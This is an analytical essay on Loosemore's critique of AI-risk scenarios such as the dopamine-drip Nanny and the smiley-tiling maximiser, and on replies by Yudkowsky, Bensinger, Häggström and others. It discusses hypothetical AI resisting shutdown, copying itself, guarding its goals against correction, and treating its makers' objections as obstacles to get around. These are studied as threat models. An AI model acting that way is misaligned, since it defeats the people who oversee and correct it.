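# Loosemore's "Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip" and the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility

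## What was Loosemore's paper arguing against?

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), Richard Loosemore argued that certain stories about artificial intelligence going wrong contradict themselves. In the best known of these stories, people build an immensely capable machine and give it the goal of making humanity happy. The machine then puts everyone, willing or not, on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. Loosemore argued that a machine clever enough to overpower humanity would know that its own reasoning can fail, yet the stories assume it would act as if it were infallible. He named that assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.

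Loosemore took the prospect of powerful AI seriously. Two years earlier, he and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had published a chapter called "Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable", about a runaway process in which machines design ever better machines. He disputed one account of what such machines would do. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, the longer version of the paper, closes by making this distinction: "There are dangers to be had from AI. These are not they."

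Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to learn and act across the range of tasks people can handle. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". In the stories at issue, it is also too capable for anyone to stop. Its aims usually come from a utility function, a rule that gives every possible state of the world a score. The machine works out what each available action might lead to, weights the score of each outcome by its probability, and takes the action with the highest expected total. This procedure doesn't include checking whether the scoring rule was a sensible one to install.

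Most of the writers Loosemore criticised belonged to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, which works on the risks of superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known researcher, published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* there in 2001, when it was called the Singularity Institute. Bostrom's definition appears in MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, alongside the AI researcher Shane Legg's working definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". By Legg's definition, a machine with a ridiculous goal can still be extremely intelligent. Loosemore did not accept that definition, and much of the later argument returns to this disagreement.

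### The three scenarios

The dopamine drip in Loosemore's title comes from "Moral Machines", an online piece that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote for *The New Yorker* in November 2012. Marcus was mostly concerned with driverless cars and robot soldiers, but he remarked in passing that a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure "might consign us all to an intravenous dopamine drip". He added that almost any easy fix ends up as the tale of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which a genie gives people what they asked for instead of what they wanted.

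A post on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this dispute took place, pointed out that Marcus's Sorcerer's Apprentice line linked to a Singularity Institute chapter (*"Moral Machines" article in the New Yorker links to SI paper*). The chapter was almost certainly Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), which came out in the same volume as Loosemore and Goertzel's. Loosemore complained that these scenarios "only cite each other for support". In this case he had a point, because the magazine article he took as a sign of the idea's spread drew on the institute that had produced the idea.

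Muehlhauser and Helm wanted to show that human values are too complicated to write down as a short rule. They took a moral theory, imagined an unstoppable machine carrying it out exactly as written, and looked at the result. If programmers defined pleasure by the brain science of the day, which treats it as a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to a sensation, a machine maximising that gloss could rebuild people's brains so that a single easily produced experience, such as lying still on the ground, received as much of it as possible. Having the machine satisfy desires instead does not help. People's desires often conflict with other people's, and many people have desires that conflict with each other, so rewriting the desires would be easier than satisfying them.

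Luke Muehlhauser also wrote the FAQ passage that Loosemore quoted at length. It says that a superintelligence programmed to maximise happiness might find it easier to rewire the brain so that "humans are happiest when sitting quietly in jars" than to run a utopia catering to people as they are. The passage has the same purpose as the chapter. Elsewhere in the FAQ, MIRI adds that "Maximize human happiness" looks like a simple instruction because it has few words, but philosophers and scientists have failed for centuries to say exactly what it means.

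Loosemore compared two descriptions of this machine, that it is intelligent enough to be unstoppable and that it believes benevolence towards humanity might involve doing something to people violently against their will. He wrote that most of us would doubt the sanity of a person who proposed bottling everyone for their own happiness, and asked why we would call a machine superintelligent if it proposed the same thing.

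The force of this argument depends partly on the FAQ's wording. In the version Loosemore quoted, the machine was "successfully designed with motivations of benevolence towards humanity". The FAQ now reads "superficially benevolent motivations". A truly benevolent machine that forces people into jars does sound like a contradiction, but there is no contradiction if the machine's goal only resembled benevolence until someone looked at what it scored highly. Loosemore had reason to criticize the older wording, which was careless, but the scenario is still coherent with the new wording.

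Loosemore's Gobbling Psychopath differs from the other stories, although he lumped them together, because it doesn't depend on anyone misdescribing happiness. It comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, whose 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives" predicted that an AGI would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources with no regard for anyone's safety. Omohundro argued that energy, computing power and continued existence help with almost any goal, so a machine built to pursue goals will tend to pursue those things too. MIRI's FAQ also lists self-improvement and protecting the machine's original goals from change.

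Omohundro hedged the prediction. The sentence Loosemore quoted begins "Without special precautions", and in another, the machine behaves like a human sociopath "without explicit goals to the contrary". In the 2015 version, Loosemore nonetheless said Omohundro believed that every AI, however well designed, will turn into a gobbling psychopath. That claim is stronger than anything in the quoted passages, which allow that a designer who takes precautions might prevent this.

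The last of the three, the Smiley Tiling Berserker, comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 book chapter on AI and global risk. In this scenario, engineers train a neural network (a program that adjusts many internal numbers until its outputs match a set of labelled examples) to tell smiling faces from frowning ones, then build it into a powerful AI as the thing to maximise. The network might classify a tiny drawing of a smiley face with real human smiles. If it did, the AI, once it had the technology, could score best by covering the galaxy in microscopic smileys. Yudkowsky offered this as an example of what he called technical failure, in which the code runs exactly as written but doesn't do what its programmers expected. He also argued that such a system could behave well throughout its development, because it would not yet have the power to make the things its scoring rule got wrong.

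### Hibbard and Yudkowsky

The smiley machine was a caricature of a real proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. In a 2001 article, Hibbard had suggested giving intelligent machines an innate love of humanity. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more capable ones as their basic emotional values, with human happiness as the reward. When Yudkowsky circulated a draft of his chapter in 2006, Hibbard objected on the SL4 mailing list, and the two argued from 5 to 15 June under the subject line "Re: Two draft papers".

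Hibbard (2006), in the opening message of *Re: Two draft papers*, protested that Yudkowsky had assumed an absurdly poor version of his idea. He wrote that anyone able to build a superintelligence will also be able to build a recognizer of human expressions that is better than any person and "will certainly not be fooled" by molecular smileys. Yudkowsky (2006) replied in the same thread the next day that Hibbard was imagining a machine that receives its code, reads it over, and hands it back if it looks wrong. "The AI *is* the code," he wrote. He argued that while the machine is weak it cannot make molecular smileys, so its trainers cannot mark one as a mistake. By the time it can make them, the value it places on a galaxy of tiny smiles far outweighs its trainers' frowns.

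Hibbard then asked whether the claim was that machines of this kind must fail at intelligence or that they must fail at friendliness. In his second message of *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) complained that the smiley story assumed success at intelligence everywhere except in the part that recognises people, where it assumed an absurd failure. He also withdrew the hard-wiring. He now wanted the machine to keep learning what humans and their happiness look like, with people's agreement as the reward for learning it correctly, and he asked Yudkowsky to attack that design instead.

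Yudkowsky chose friendliness and answered on 12 June. In this second reply in *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) granted that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a human smile. Any program can, since the two images consist of different pixels, but the machine may still put them in the same class. In his example, the training data contain three human smiles, marked as positive, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, marked as negative. Later the machine meets new items, including two human smiles and three smileys. One rule picks out only the two human smiles and another picks out all five, and both rules fit every label the machine has received. Neither the new items nor more computing power can show which rule its makers had in mind, so that information has to come from somewhere else.

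He supported this point with an often-repeated, possibly apocryphal story about US Army researchers who trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks and found that it had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. He said a network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake if trained on the same pictures.

Hibbard (2006), in his third message of *Re: Two draft papers*, replied that people agree very widely about such classes, and that nobody takes a molecular smiley for a human being. He wrote that a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn to sort things as people do "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans". That condition supports Yudkowsky on the narrow question, because it means that intelligence alone does not produce the agreement and someone has to reward the machine for it. Yudkowsky had already objected that a machine rewarded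 for human agreement might fill space with tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!", but he did little to develop the objection. Hibbard had listed six conditions for a fairer test, among them a machine that keeps relearning what people are and builds a model of what makes each of them happy in the long run. Yudkowsky compared these to deck chairs on the Titanic and said he had other work to do. They did not settle whether a system that never stops learning from people would fail as the smile classifier did.

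Loosemore quoted the bluntest version of Hibbard's objection and called the reaction quite reasonable. It comes from *Reply to AIRisk*, a web page with links to the whole correspondence, where Hibbard (2006) wrote that Yudkowsky assumes an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy and yet "so unintelligent that it cannot distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human face". Loosemore did not quote the June emails, in which Yudkowsky had said outright that the machine could distinguish them. Yudkowsky later retold the quarrel in a post called *Magical Categories* and returned to it in a 2011 conference paper.

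In the 2011 paper, Yudkowsky wrote that even a million labelled images give no assurance that the simplest boundary around the positive ones will exclude every molecular smiley a machine could engineer. Even if it did exclude them all, the machine would still turn the galaxy into as many "smiling human faces" as the available matter allows. He thought people who find this incredible are picturing a "ghost-in-the-machine", an agent with good sense of its own that looks over its code and corrects its programmers' mistakes. Loosemore focused on that phrase and answered that no ghost is necessary, because programmers could write a separate part of the system to compare the system's plans with what they say they intended.

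The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had also noticed this oddity, which he called the "singularity paradox": people fear that superintelligent machines will be too dumb to have common sense.

### The order of events

Loosemore first made his case in 2012 in "The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence", an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that discussed Marcus's dopamine drip. The best-known reply to Loosemore, which Rob Bensinger posted on LessWrong in 2013, answers that essay, though readers often take it for a reply to the 2014 paper. Bensinger argued that a machine could fully understand what its makers wanted and have no reason to care. Loosemore protested that he had never made the claim Bensinger refuted.

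Loosemore's paper followed in March 2014, at a spring symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, among papers on safe motivation and self-improvement in machines. Its case centres on the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. Loosemore does not cite Bensinger in it, but he rejects the charge that critics expect machines to share human values. In May 2015 he posted the longer version on LessWrong, where it drew a long and often bad-tempered comment thread. By then he had softened his 2014 claim that a machine that discovered the contradiction in its own design would "spontaneously self-modify to make itself safe". He now wrote that it would make itself less unstable and "(probably) safer".

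## What is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, and how does the argument from it run?

Loosemore argued that the disaster scenarios depend on the assumption that every future AI will belong to one family of designs, which he called Canonical Logical AI (CLAI). He thought the bizarre behaviour in the scenarios came from that family's weaknesses, and he described another family, Swarm Relaxation Intelligence, which he expected to behave much better.

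### The two designs

A CLAI stores its knowledge in "atoms", each of which represents something in the world. Logical machinery combines the atoms into statements about the world, each with some degree of truth, and rules of inference produce new statements from old ones. Loosemore added two restrictions. An atom may not contain active machinery of its own, because combinations of such atoms would behave unpredictably. Each atom must also mean something by itself, so a cluster of individually meaningless atoms cannot represent a cat. These restrictions apply only to the core of the system, so a CLAI could still use a neural network for vision.

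The motivation and goal management system is the part that matters for the stories. It stores the machine's goals as statements, in the same form as its facts, and splits each goal into subgoals that would achieve it. It also steers the machine towards the highest expected score on its utility function. Loosemore traced this arrangement to means-ends analysis, a planning method that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used in an early problem-solving program.

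In a swarm relaxation system, the atoms have machinery of their own and need not mean anything individually. They are connected by large numbers of weak constraints, which are preferences that the system can override when enough other constraints conflict with them. The system thinks by letting all its atoms adjust at once until they settle into a state that satisfies the constraints as well as possible. Its motives would work in the same way, so it would have no single goal statement whose bad wording could ruin everything. In the comments under the 2015 version, Loosemore admitted that, as a result, nobody can prove mathematically that such a system will behave correctly. This is a serious drawback in a design recommended for its safety.

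Loosemore then counted the systems of each kind that work at or near human level. He put the number for CLAI at "precisely zero" and the number for swarm relaxation at approximately seven billion, meaning the human population. The comparison is funny but weak evidence, because it counts people as examples of a machine design on the theory that human thought works by weak constraints. Loosemore wrote in 2015 that nobody had built a swarm relaxation AGI, so the count for machines was zero for both kinds. The zero for CLAI does support a narrower complaint, that people who wrote confidently about what a CLAI superintelligence *will* do had no example to go on. But the human examples do little to show that swarm relaxation is safe, since some people have pursued a single aim with terrible results.

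### The Doctrine and the argument from it

The simplest reasoning engine starts from axioms and adds only what it can prove. Engineers long ago loosened this scheme by letting programs retract beliefs and work with probabilities. Loosemore thought his opponents had still kept the original assumption that once the system decides something is true, "that is the end of the story". He called this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. A machine that follows it can reach a conclusion, encounter evidence that the conclusion is unsound, and be "incapable of considering the hypothesis" that its own reasoning went wrong. Even if the machine attaches a probability to the conclusion, it cannot let anything else it knows count against that conclusion afterwards.

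His argument can be set out in five steps.

1. The machine is superintelligent, which is why nobody can stop it.
2. A machine that intelligent knows its reasoning can fail. Some of its concepts are vague (Loosemore's example is "infelicity"), and new information may overturn what it now believes. Its probabilities may be wrong, and updates to its reasoning engine may have unexpected effects. Limited resources also force it to cut searches short, sometimes at a point that changes the answer.
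3. The machine in the stories must nevertheless act as if its conclusions were sound, whatever evidence people show it.
4. It therefore combines "I know I am fallible" with "I must behave as if I am infallible".
5. No coherent intelligence could tolerate that combination, so the stories are "extremely implausible".

In 2015 Loosemore called this conflict "the heart of the argument". In a separate argument, he claimed that a machine so unable to recognize its own mistakes could never have become powerful. The second step is hard to dispute, but the third and fifth need more support than he gave them.

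### Do his opponents hold the Doctrine?

Loosemore's first piece of evidence is an imagined conversation in which the programmers tell the Nanny that its reasoning engine can make errors, and that a design fault that sets it against their intentions is a perfect example. They then challenge it over the dopamine drip. In Loosemore's 2014 version, the scenarios make sense only if the machine replies "I don't care." In the 2015 version, the machine adds that its conclusions are correct because of the Doctrine.

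Loosemore wrote both parts of the conversation, so it shows only what he took his opponents to believe. A machine that says "I don't care" might be entirely open to correction about facts, and only Loosemore's longer ending commits it to the Doctrine. The programmers' speech also confuses two different faults. The machine has reasoned badly if it wrongly predicts that dopamine will produce pleasure, but it may have reasoned perfectly if its builders gave it the wrong goal.

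His other evidence is the Golem Genie, an unstoppable genie imagined by Muehlhauser and Helm. It gives people fifty years to supply it with a set of moral principles, then enforces those principles throughout the universe for ever. They expected bad results partly because of the genie's "Literalness", meaning that it "recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values" and so violates what people regard as common sense. Loosemore misread this as a clear statement of the Doctrine. The passage is about what kind of instructions the genie accepts, and a genie could enforce a rule literally while constantly revising its beliefs about how to carry the rule out. Loosemore also accused the pair of crediting the machine with more common sense than humans have, but they described common sense as a set of human psychological adaptations that an artificial mind might lack.

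The LessWrong commenter Furcas began the thread *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* by calling the Doctrine "completely crazy" and denying that Yudkowsky or Muehlhauser believed it. Loosemore replied that he had talked to Omohundro at the 2014 workshop, and that Omohundro "accepted without hesitation" that the Doctrine was implicit in all the types of AI they were discussing. This would be better evidence than the genie, but it is Loosemore's memory of the conversation, and its value depends on what Omohundro understood the Doctrine to be.

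### Acting without certainty

Even if the machine does act on its conclusions over people's protests, it need not be contradicting itself. A doctor who prescribes the treatment most likely to work knows she may be wrong, and nobody calls her incoherent. A machine that maximises expected utility is in the same position. As a formula, the score of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(outcome | *a*) × U(outcome)

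The machine's doubts go into the probabilities, P, and nothing in the calculation requires the action with the highest score to be certainly right.

Suppose that a plan has an 80 percent chance of gaining 100 points and a 20 percent chance of losing 50. Acting at once is worth 80 − 10 = 70 points on average. Suppose also that the machine can give up 1 point to ask an expert who always knows whether the plan will work, and can drop the plan if it won't. Asking first is worth 80 + 0 − 1 = 79 points on average, so the machine's knowledge that it can err makes it more careful, and it asks.

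But asking is useful only if the answer could change the machine's choice. If the utility function counts dopamine, the machine has reason to ask the programmers whether the pump will break, but not whether they meant dopamine by "happiness", because their answer to that wouldn't change the score of any outcome. The machine can disregard them on that point without thinking itself infallible about anything.

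Loosemore could reply that real machines are not ideal maximisers. A planner that fixed on its first answer and stopped taking in evidence would fit his Doctrine exactly, and he was right that engineers add "sanity checks" to prevent such failures. But his opponents were describing a machine that is extremely good at maximising, and this planner would be bad at it.

In 2015 Loosemore also appealed to elementary logic. Students learn, he wrote, that a massive contradiction at the core of a reasoning system will spread through its knowledge and bring it down. That danger arises when a system asserts both a statement and its denial. A system that accepts the statement "I am fallible" does not deny it by following the instruction "carry out the best plan you have found."

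### A second version of the Doctrine

When readers pressed him, Loosemore restated the Doctrine using a gardening machine whose goal is to pick strawberries. Its planner concludes with certainty that it should use a flamethrower. The machine can foresee that the kitchen will receive charcoal instead of strawberries, and it hears people protesting. It also knows that bad programming has caused this and will force it to go ahead anyway. Loosemore now wrote that the Doctrine was "just a shorthand phrase" for a machine in that position.

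The example doesn't help Loosemore much. Charcoal would presumably score badly on any sensible goal of fetching strawberries, so a utility maximiser would drop the flamethrower without being advised to. But the dopamine drip scores well on the Nanny's actual goal.

A commenter in the thread about the Doctrine noticed that its definition had changed. In the original version, which the commenter called "DLI v1", the machine does dumb things because it thinks they are correct. In "DLI2" it realises they are dumb and is "tragically compelled to do them anyway". The commenter thought the name "infallibility" suited only the original, and that the new version was more like inevitability. Loosemore replied that he saw no substantial difference and had meant something very close to the second. He added that if the idea was unclear, it was because the people who proposed such machines had not thought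 it through.

The commenter was right, and the difference damages the argument. The fourth step needs a machine committed to its own infallibility, but the compelled machine knows exactly what is wrong with it. Loosemore answered that the machine acts as though its planner were always right, and that this amounts to an implicit belief. By that standard, someone who smokes despite knowing the risks implicitly believes that cigarettes are harmless. Another commenter suggested that "goal infallibility" would better describe Loosemore's target, because the machine may doubt any of its beliefs but has no standard by which its goal could be mistaken.

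In the same exchange, Loosemore conceded that with certain types of planning mechanism "you absolutely would get the crazy (to us) behaviors" his opponents described. He wasn't worried, because he thought machines with such planners would never become clever enough to be dangerous. That may be true, but it is a prediction about engineering, and he had promised in the paper to show that the scenarios were logically incoherent.

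### Would the machine redesign itself?

Loosemore ended the 2014 paper by predicting that a CLAI that discovered the contradiction in its design would turn itself into a Swarm Relaxation Intelligence. He also predicted that it would put its checking code, which compares its plans with its programmers' intentions, in the most secure place it could.

In the more practical 2015 version, developers close to building a human-level CLAI would recruit it to help redesign itself, long before they gave it access to any dopamine. It would tell them that its reasoning engine was unstable and recommend swarm relaxation, which should also make it more intelligent. Loosemore stressed that it would do this to avoid instability, not out of regard for human values. He saw the change as an extension of engineers' existing practice of adding sanity checks, which in a swarm relaxation system "have actually become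 all of the work".

In the 2015 abstract, Loosemore no longer claims that the machine will make itself safe, and he is more tentative in other ways too. "We find" became "I suggest", the "logical contradiction" became an "incoherence", and the machine no longer detects it "immediately". He was right to drop the safety claim, because a perfectly stable machine can have a terrible goal. But he is still as confident in his conclusion, where he writes that even the worst-designed CLAI "will never become" one of the monsters.

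A commenter in a 2014 LessWrong open thread replied that an agent judges any change to its goal by the goal it already has. Suppose someone tries to build a killer robot, gets a sign wrong, and ends up with an extremely capable Gandhi. Telling the robot that it was supposed to destroy a village will not turn it into a killer, however intelligent it is. A defender of Loosemore objected that no natural mind seems to work like this, since people do abandon their religions, and he doubted that machines built this way could work at all. The first commenter answered that such changes affect only lower-level goals, which a higher goal may allow an agent to revise, and that human brains are poor at protecting whatever top-level goals they have.

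A reader of Loosemore's 2015 essay made a similar point about his claim that swarm relaxation would be the "best way" to remove the contradiction. The reader argued that the machine needs some measure of what is best, and that a CLAI's measure is the goal its builders installed.

This reply defeats the prediction. Faulty reasoning lowers a machine's score under almost any goal, so a CLAI would have good reason to repair its searches and clarify its concepts, perhaps even by adopting something like swarm relaxation. It would have no comparable reason to change what it gives points for, so people could face the same goal in a more capable machine. The prediction was about CLAIs, which have a well-protected goal by definition, though Loosemore's defender may have been right that no real machine will have a goal so well protected.

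### What counts as intelligence?

Loosemore expected opponents to accuse him of anthropomorphism, for assuming either that a machine must think as people do or that it must share their values. He answered both charges by saying that he was only holding the machine to ordinary standards of consistency. This is a fair defence of the five-step argument, since none of the steps mentions human values. It works less well for the invented conversation, where the machine's supposed error is that it departed from its programmers' intentions.

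Loosemore was harsher about the definition of intelligence used by Legg and his co-author Marcus Hutter, which counts only success at reaching goals. He called it "sleight of hand". He thought a definition should begin with what seven billion people are already doing, and he complained that this one counts a CLAI as intelligent even though the CLAI would "declare itself logically bankrupt" on its first day. The work he cited was an odd target, because it is a collection of other people's definitions.

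Readers could turn the complaint on Loosemore and say he defined "superintelligence" so that no true superintelligence would do anything like the dopamine plan. Loosemore answered that the accusation fails if there are substantive grounds for separating two kinds of system. He is right, but his grounds were the contradiction argument, so the definition cannot support that argument.

Some people on the other side also disliked the word "intelligence". Muehlhauser and Helm used "machine superoptimizer" instead, because people associate intelligence with other good qualities and may therefore expect a superintelligence to be honest or modest. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, which defends the view that intelligence and goals can vary independently, concedes that "efficiency" would be a better term. With these terms, the second step of Loosemore's argument survives, because a superoptimiser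 must know where its reasoning is weak in order to plan well. The fifth loses much of its appeal, because it sounds absurd to call a machine intelligent if it ignores what its makers meant, but not to call it a superoptimiser.

The philosophers Müller and Cannon later made a more careful objection about the meaning of "intelligence". In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), they reconstructed the standard argument that AI poses a risk of human extinction from two premises. One is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The other is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. They accepted both premises, but with a different sense of "intelligence" in each. The claim about control needs *general* intelligence, meaning the human kind but more of it. The orthogonality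 thesis holds for *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. If the word changes its meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Müller and Cannon then tried using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. A generally intelligent machine should be able to reflect on its goals and revise them, as people sometimes do, while a purely instrumental one might never look beyond the task it was given. Their example is Omohundro's chess computer, which begins with the goal of playing well and goes on to think about its electricity supply and perhaps about killing everyone. This requires it to look beyond the game to the wider situation. Müller and Cannon asked why a machine that can do this would not also question whether winning at chess is worth so much, and they called drawing the line there "arbitrary".

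Loosemore similarly suspected that the machine in the stories is exactly as clever as the plot requires. But he thought the machine itself was inconsistent, while they thought the inconsistency was in the argument. They also relied on the machine's capacity for ethical reflection, which Loosemore said he didn't need. Their conclusion is also more modest. They found no sound argument for extinction by superintelligence, but accepted that a highly capable instrumental AI could do significant damage.

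The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He imagined a paperclip-maximising machine considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its only criterion for choosing between the two goals is the number of paperclips, so it will nearly always keep its current goal. This is the same argument as the open-thread reply to Loosemore, but Häggström found an exception. If a stronger machine threatened to destroy every paperclip it found, but offered to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ of them in return for a change of goal, the paperclip maximiser would agree because that would leave more paperclips.

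He also explained how a superintelligence could consider a moral thought and reject it. A machine that cares only about winning at Go might consider the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "utility" means the machine's own utility, the thought is false, and the machine will reject it for the same reason it rejects the idea that the moon is made of green cheese.

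Häggström granted that his reasoning would mostly fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. He doubted that all three conditions held, but he admitted to "a bit of circularity" in his own argument, because it assumed that a machine can have a stable final goal, which is part of the theory he was defending. Loosemore's swarm relaxation systems offer a way to deny that assumption without appealing to moral truth, because a machine whose motives consisted of countless weak constraints might have no final goal to protect. In 2015, the only working examples of such systems that Loosemore could offer were human beings.

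## Can a machine understand what its makers meant and not care?

Rob Bensinger's 2013 reply to Loosemore, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", argued that a machine can understand what its makers meant and not care. Loosemore had treated the dopamine drip as a failure of understanding. He had written that a machine unable to tell "maximize human pleasure" from putting everyone on a drip would also fail to grasp that a million amps through its own circuits would fry it, and so would be too dumb to threaten anyone's survival.

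Bensinger argued that a superintelligence could understand exactly what someone meant and still have no goal of providing it. He imagined someone who asks such a machine to fulfil his values and ends up in a heap of ashes. The wisher reasons that the disaster cannot have happened, because the machine was too intelligent to misunderstand him and too powerful to fail, and nobody had built it to hate him. On Bensinger's account, superintelligence guarantees that the machine's "map" of the world can include an accurate picture of human values, but not that its utility function is tied to those values. The machine might even predict that its programmers would wish they had written different code, but this prediction would give it no reason to stop.

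A commenter in the 2015 thread pointed out that we can infer what evolution shaped us to do and still happily subvert it for our own ends. A biologist can understand natural selection and still use contraception. Evolution had no intentions, so the comparison with a machine's makers isn't exact, but it shows that learning where a goal came from need not change the goal.

In the same thread, Furcas applied Bensinger's distinction to Loosemore's invented conversation between the Nanny and its programmers. Furcas argued that the machine would listen to the protests and revise its beliefs rather than defend its conclusions as infallible, but would then think that "these conclusions don't have much to do with what I care about". It would know that people are very unhappy in the seconds before it makes them extremely happy until the end of the universe. Furcas wrote that making AI friendly is "mostly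 about goals, not beliefs". People have to pick the right goals, encode them correctly, and make sure that the machine won't want to replace them with worse ones once it can modify itself.

The commenter who proposed the name "goal infallibility" described two versions of the Nanny. The first has the goal of making human brain chemistry resemble a sample in its training data. It will take advice on how to do this, but appeals to "true happiness" or "human rights" cannot persuade it that it has misread its goal, because neither has anything to do with brain chemistry. The second has the goal of doing whatever its programmers tell it will make humans happy. Its programmers can correct it, since it may have misunderstood them, but nobody can convince it to listen to the rest of humanity instead.

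Another participant asked "Which AI?" and complained that people were treating a feature of one architecture as a universal truth. The first commenter thought the point was no more controversial than saying that programs execute their code, and treated whatever process changes a machine's values as its real, fixed value. The objector replied that this stretches the word "goal". When a paperclip-making machine crashes because of its code, we don't say that crashing was its goal all along. The objector was right, since all software follows its code but only some of it has a lasting goal. Bensinger's distinction shows what is possible for a machine with a lasting goal, but his supporters needed separate evidence that real machines would turn out that way.

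### The same beliefs with two different goals

Suppose a machine's utility function counts only measured pleasure. The machine believes the dopamine drip has a 90 percent chance of working and would earn 100 points if it did. It believes a plan for ordinary good lives has a 95 percent chance of working and would earn 60. Failure earns nothing in either case. The machine is 99 percent sure that its makers would object to the drip, and certain that they would accept the ordinary lives.

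The drip is worth 0.90 × 100 = 90 points on average and the ordinary lives are worth 0.95 × 60 = 57, so the machine chooses the drip. Neither calculation includes the machine's 99 percent confidence that its makers would object.

A scoring rule closer to what the makers meant would give the same points as before, but only for outcomes the makers would accept. With the same beliefs, the drip would then earn its 100 points only if it works and the makers turn out not to object. If those two things are independent, its expected score is 0.90 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.9 points.

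| Plan | Scored on measured pleasure | Scored on pleasure the makers would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine drip | 90 | 0.9 |
| Ordinary good lives | 57 | 57 |

The choice reverses although the machine has learned nothing new. The first machine also responds to evidence. It would give up the drip if it estimated the chance of success at below 57 percent, and protests might lower its estimate because angry people could break the pumps. The first calculation can therefore include the makers' objections, but only as an obstacle, which gives the machine a reason to get around its makers.

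### Loosemore's answers

Loosemore did not accept that talk of goals answered his argument. When a commenter restated MIRI's position in Bensinger's phrase, Loosemore replied that this was "simply repeating" statements his paper had already shown to be incoherent. That reply would be good if the paper had found a contradiction, but a description is consistent if an example fits it, and the first machine above fits this one. It can be wrong and knows this, and it picks the drip even though it knows what its makers want. The example doesn't prove that anyone could or would build such a machine.

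Loosemore also argued that the Nanny would have overwhelming evidence that the drip worked against its own goal. Screams and pleas to stop are evidence of extreme unhappiness, and the programmers could explain that happiness involves many desires that dopamine leaves out. A machine whose goal was happiness in the ordinary sense ought to find this evidence decisive. But a machine that counts measured pleasure would weigh a short period of screaming against many years on the drip, and it would learn from the explanation only that humans use the word "happiness" differently.

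One commenter illustrated the confusion with a machine that reads its own source code and finds that it must maximise a function called "programmersSatisfied". Loosemore's argument works only if the machine notices that maximising this function won't satisfy the programmers. The commenter thought it more likely that the machine would ignore the function's name, or conclude that the programmers had told it exactly what would satisfy them.

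Loosemore reports that Omohundro accepted the Doctrine, but this may be a small concession. Loosemore later wrote that the Doctrine, as he defined it, "borders on self-evidently true", because it is only a label for behaviour his opponents openly predict. If Omohundro understood it that way, he conceded that his machines would carry on despite people's protests. Furcas said they would too, and explained the behaviour without appealing to any belief in infallibility.

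### Could such a machine become powerful?

Loosemore had a better argument, which doesn't depend on finding a contradiction. In his 2015 essay, he asked why anyone would suppose that the machine had ignored an inconvenient truth only once. More likely, he argued, it had "spent its entire childhood pulling the same kind of stunt", and then it could hardly have become superintelligent. In a comment, he compared the scenario to a claim that a sea slug had bitten off a swimmer's leg. You can reject that claim without redefining "sea slug", because the animal is too small and its mouth is made of mucus. He thought a machine that couldn't handle context was just as badly equipped to outwit humanity.

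A defender of Loosemore in the 2014 open thread proposed a mechanism for this. Goals are usually vague, so a machine told to build a hotel must use its general intelligence to decide whether a hotel a few nanometres wide would do, or one that reaches into orbit. If it can't work out what people mean by "make humans happy", with all of human literature and every human brain available to study, the same fault should ruin its attempts to improve itself. For it to fail only at understanding what people mean, someone would have to program it to be "selectively stupid". The defender also imagined a robot that tries to earn a university diploma by killing the students and kidnapping a professor to sign the certificate, and argued that its developers would have scrapped such a robot early on, because it would already have gone wrong in similar ways.

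The opponent in that exchange compared the machine to a judge who must apply a strict law that leaves no room for interpretation. However intelligent the judge is, he won't ask the accused how to read the law. Programmers would write code meant to represent happiness rather than give the machine the word "happy" and let it work out the meaning. Greater intelligence would not change what that code rewards.

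The two were describing different machines. If a machine has to interpret a goal given in words, poor understanding will damage everything it does, as the defender said. But when the goal is a measure fixed in code, the machine's understanding of people can keep improving while the measure stays the same. A participant in the 2015 thread similarly said that there is little to fear if the same software both understands human values and carries out plans, but a risk if different software does each job.

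Loosemore's argument fails for a machine with a fixed measure, because false beliefs lead the machine to choices that score lower, while its makers' regret has no effect on the score. Suppose that the machine in the example is wrong about the pump, and the drip has only a 50 percent chance of working. The machine expects 90 points from the drip but will get 50 on average, when ordinary lives would have brought it 57. A machine that keeps making such mistakes will do badly by its own measure and stay weak. Bensinger made a related argument about development. He argued that intelligence is useful for almost any goal, and that it is easy to let reality reward a machine for being smarter. He thought it much harder to arrange for reality to reward correct answers to ethical dilemmas.

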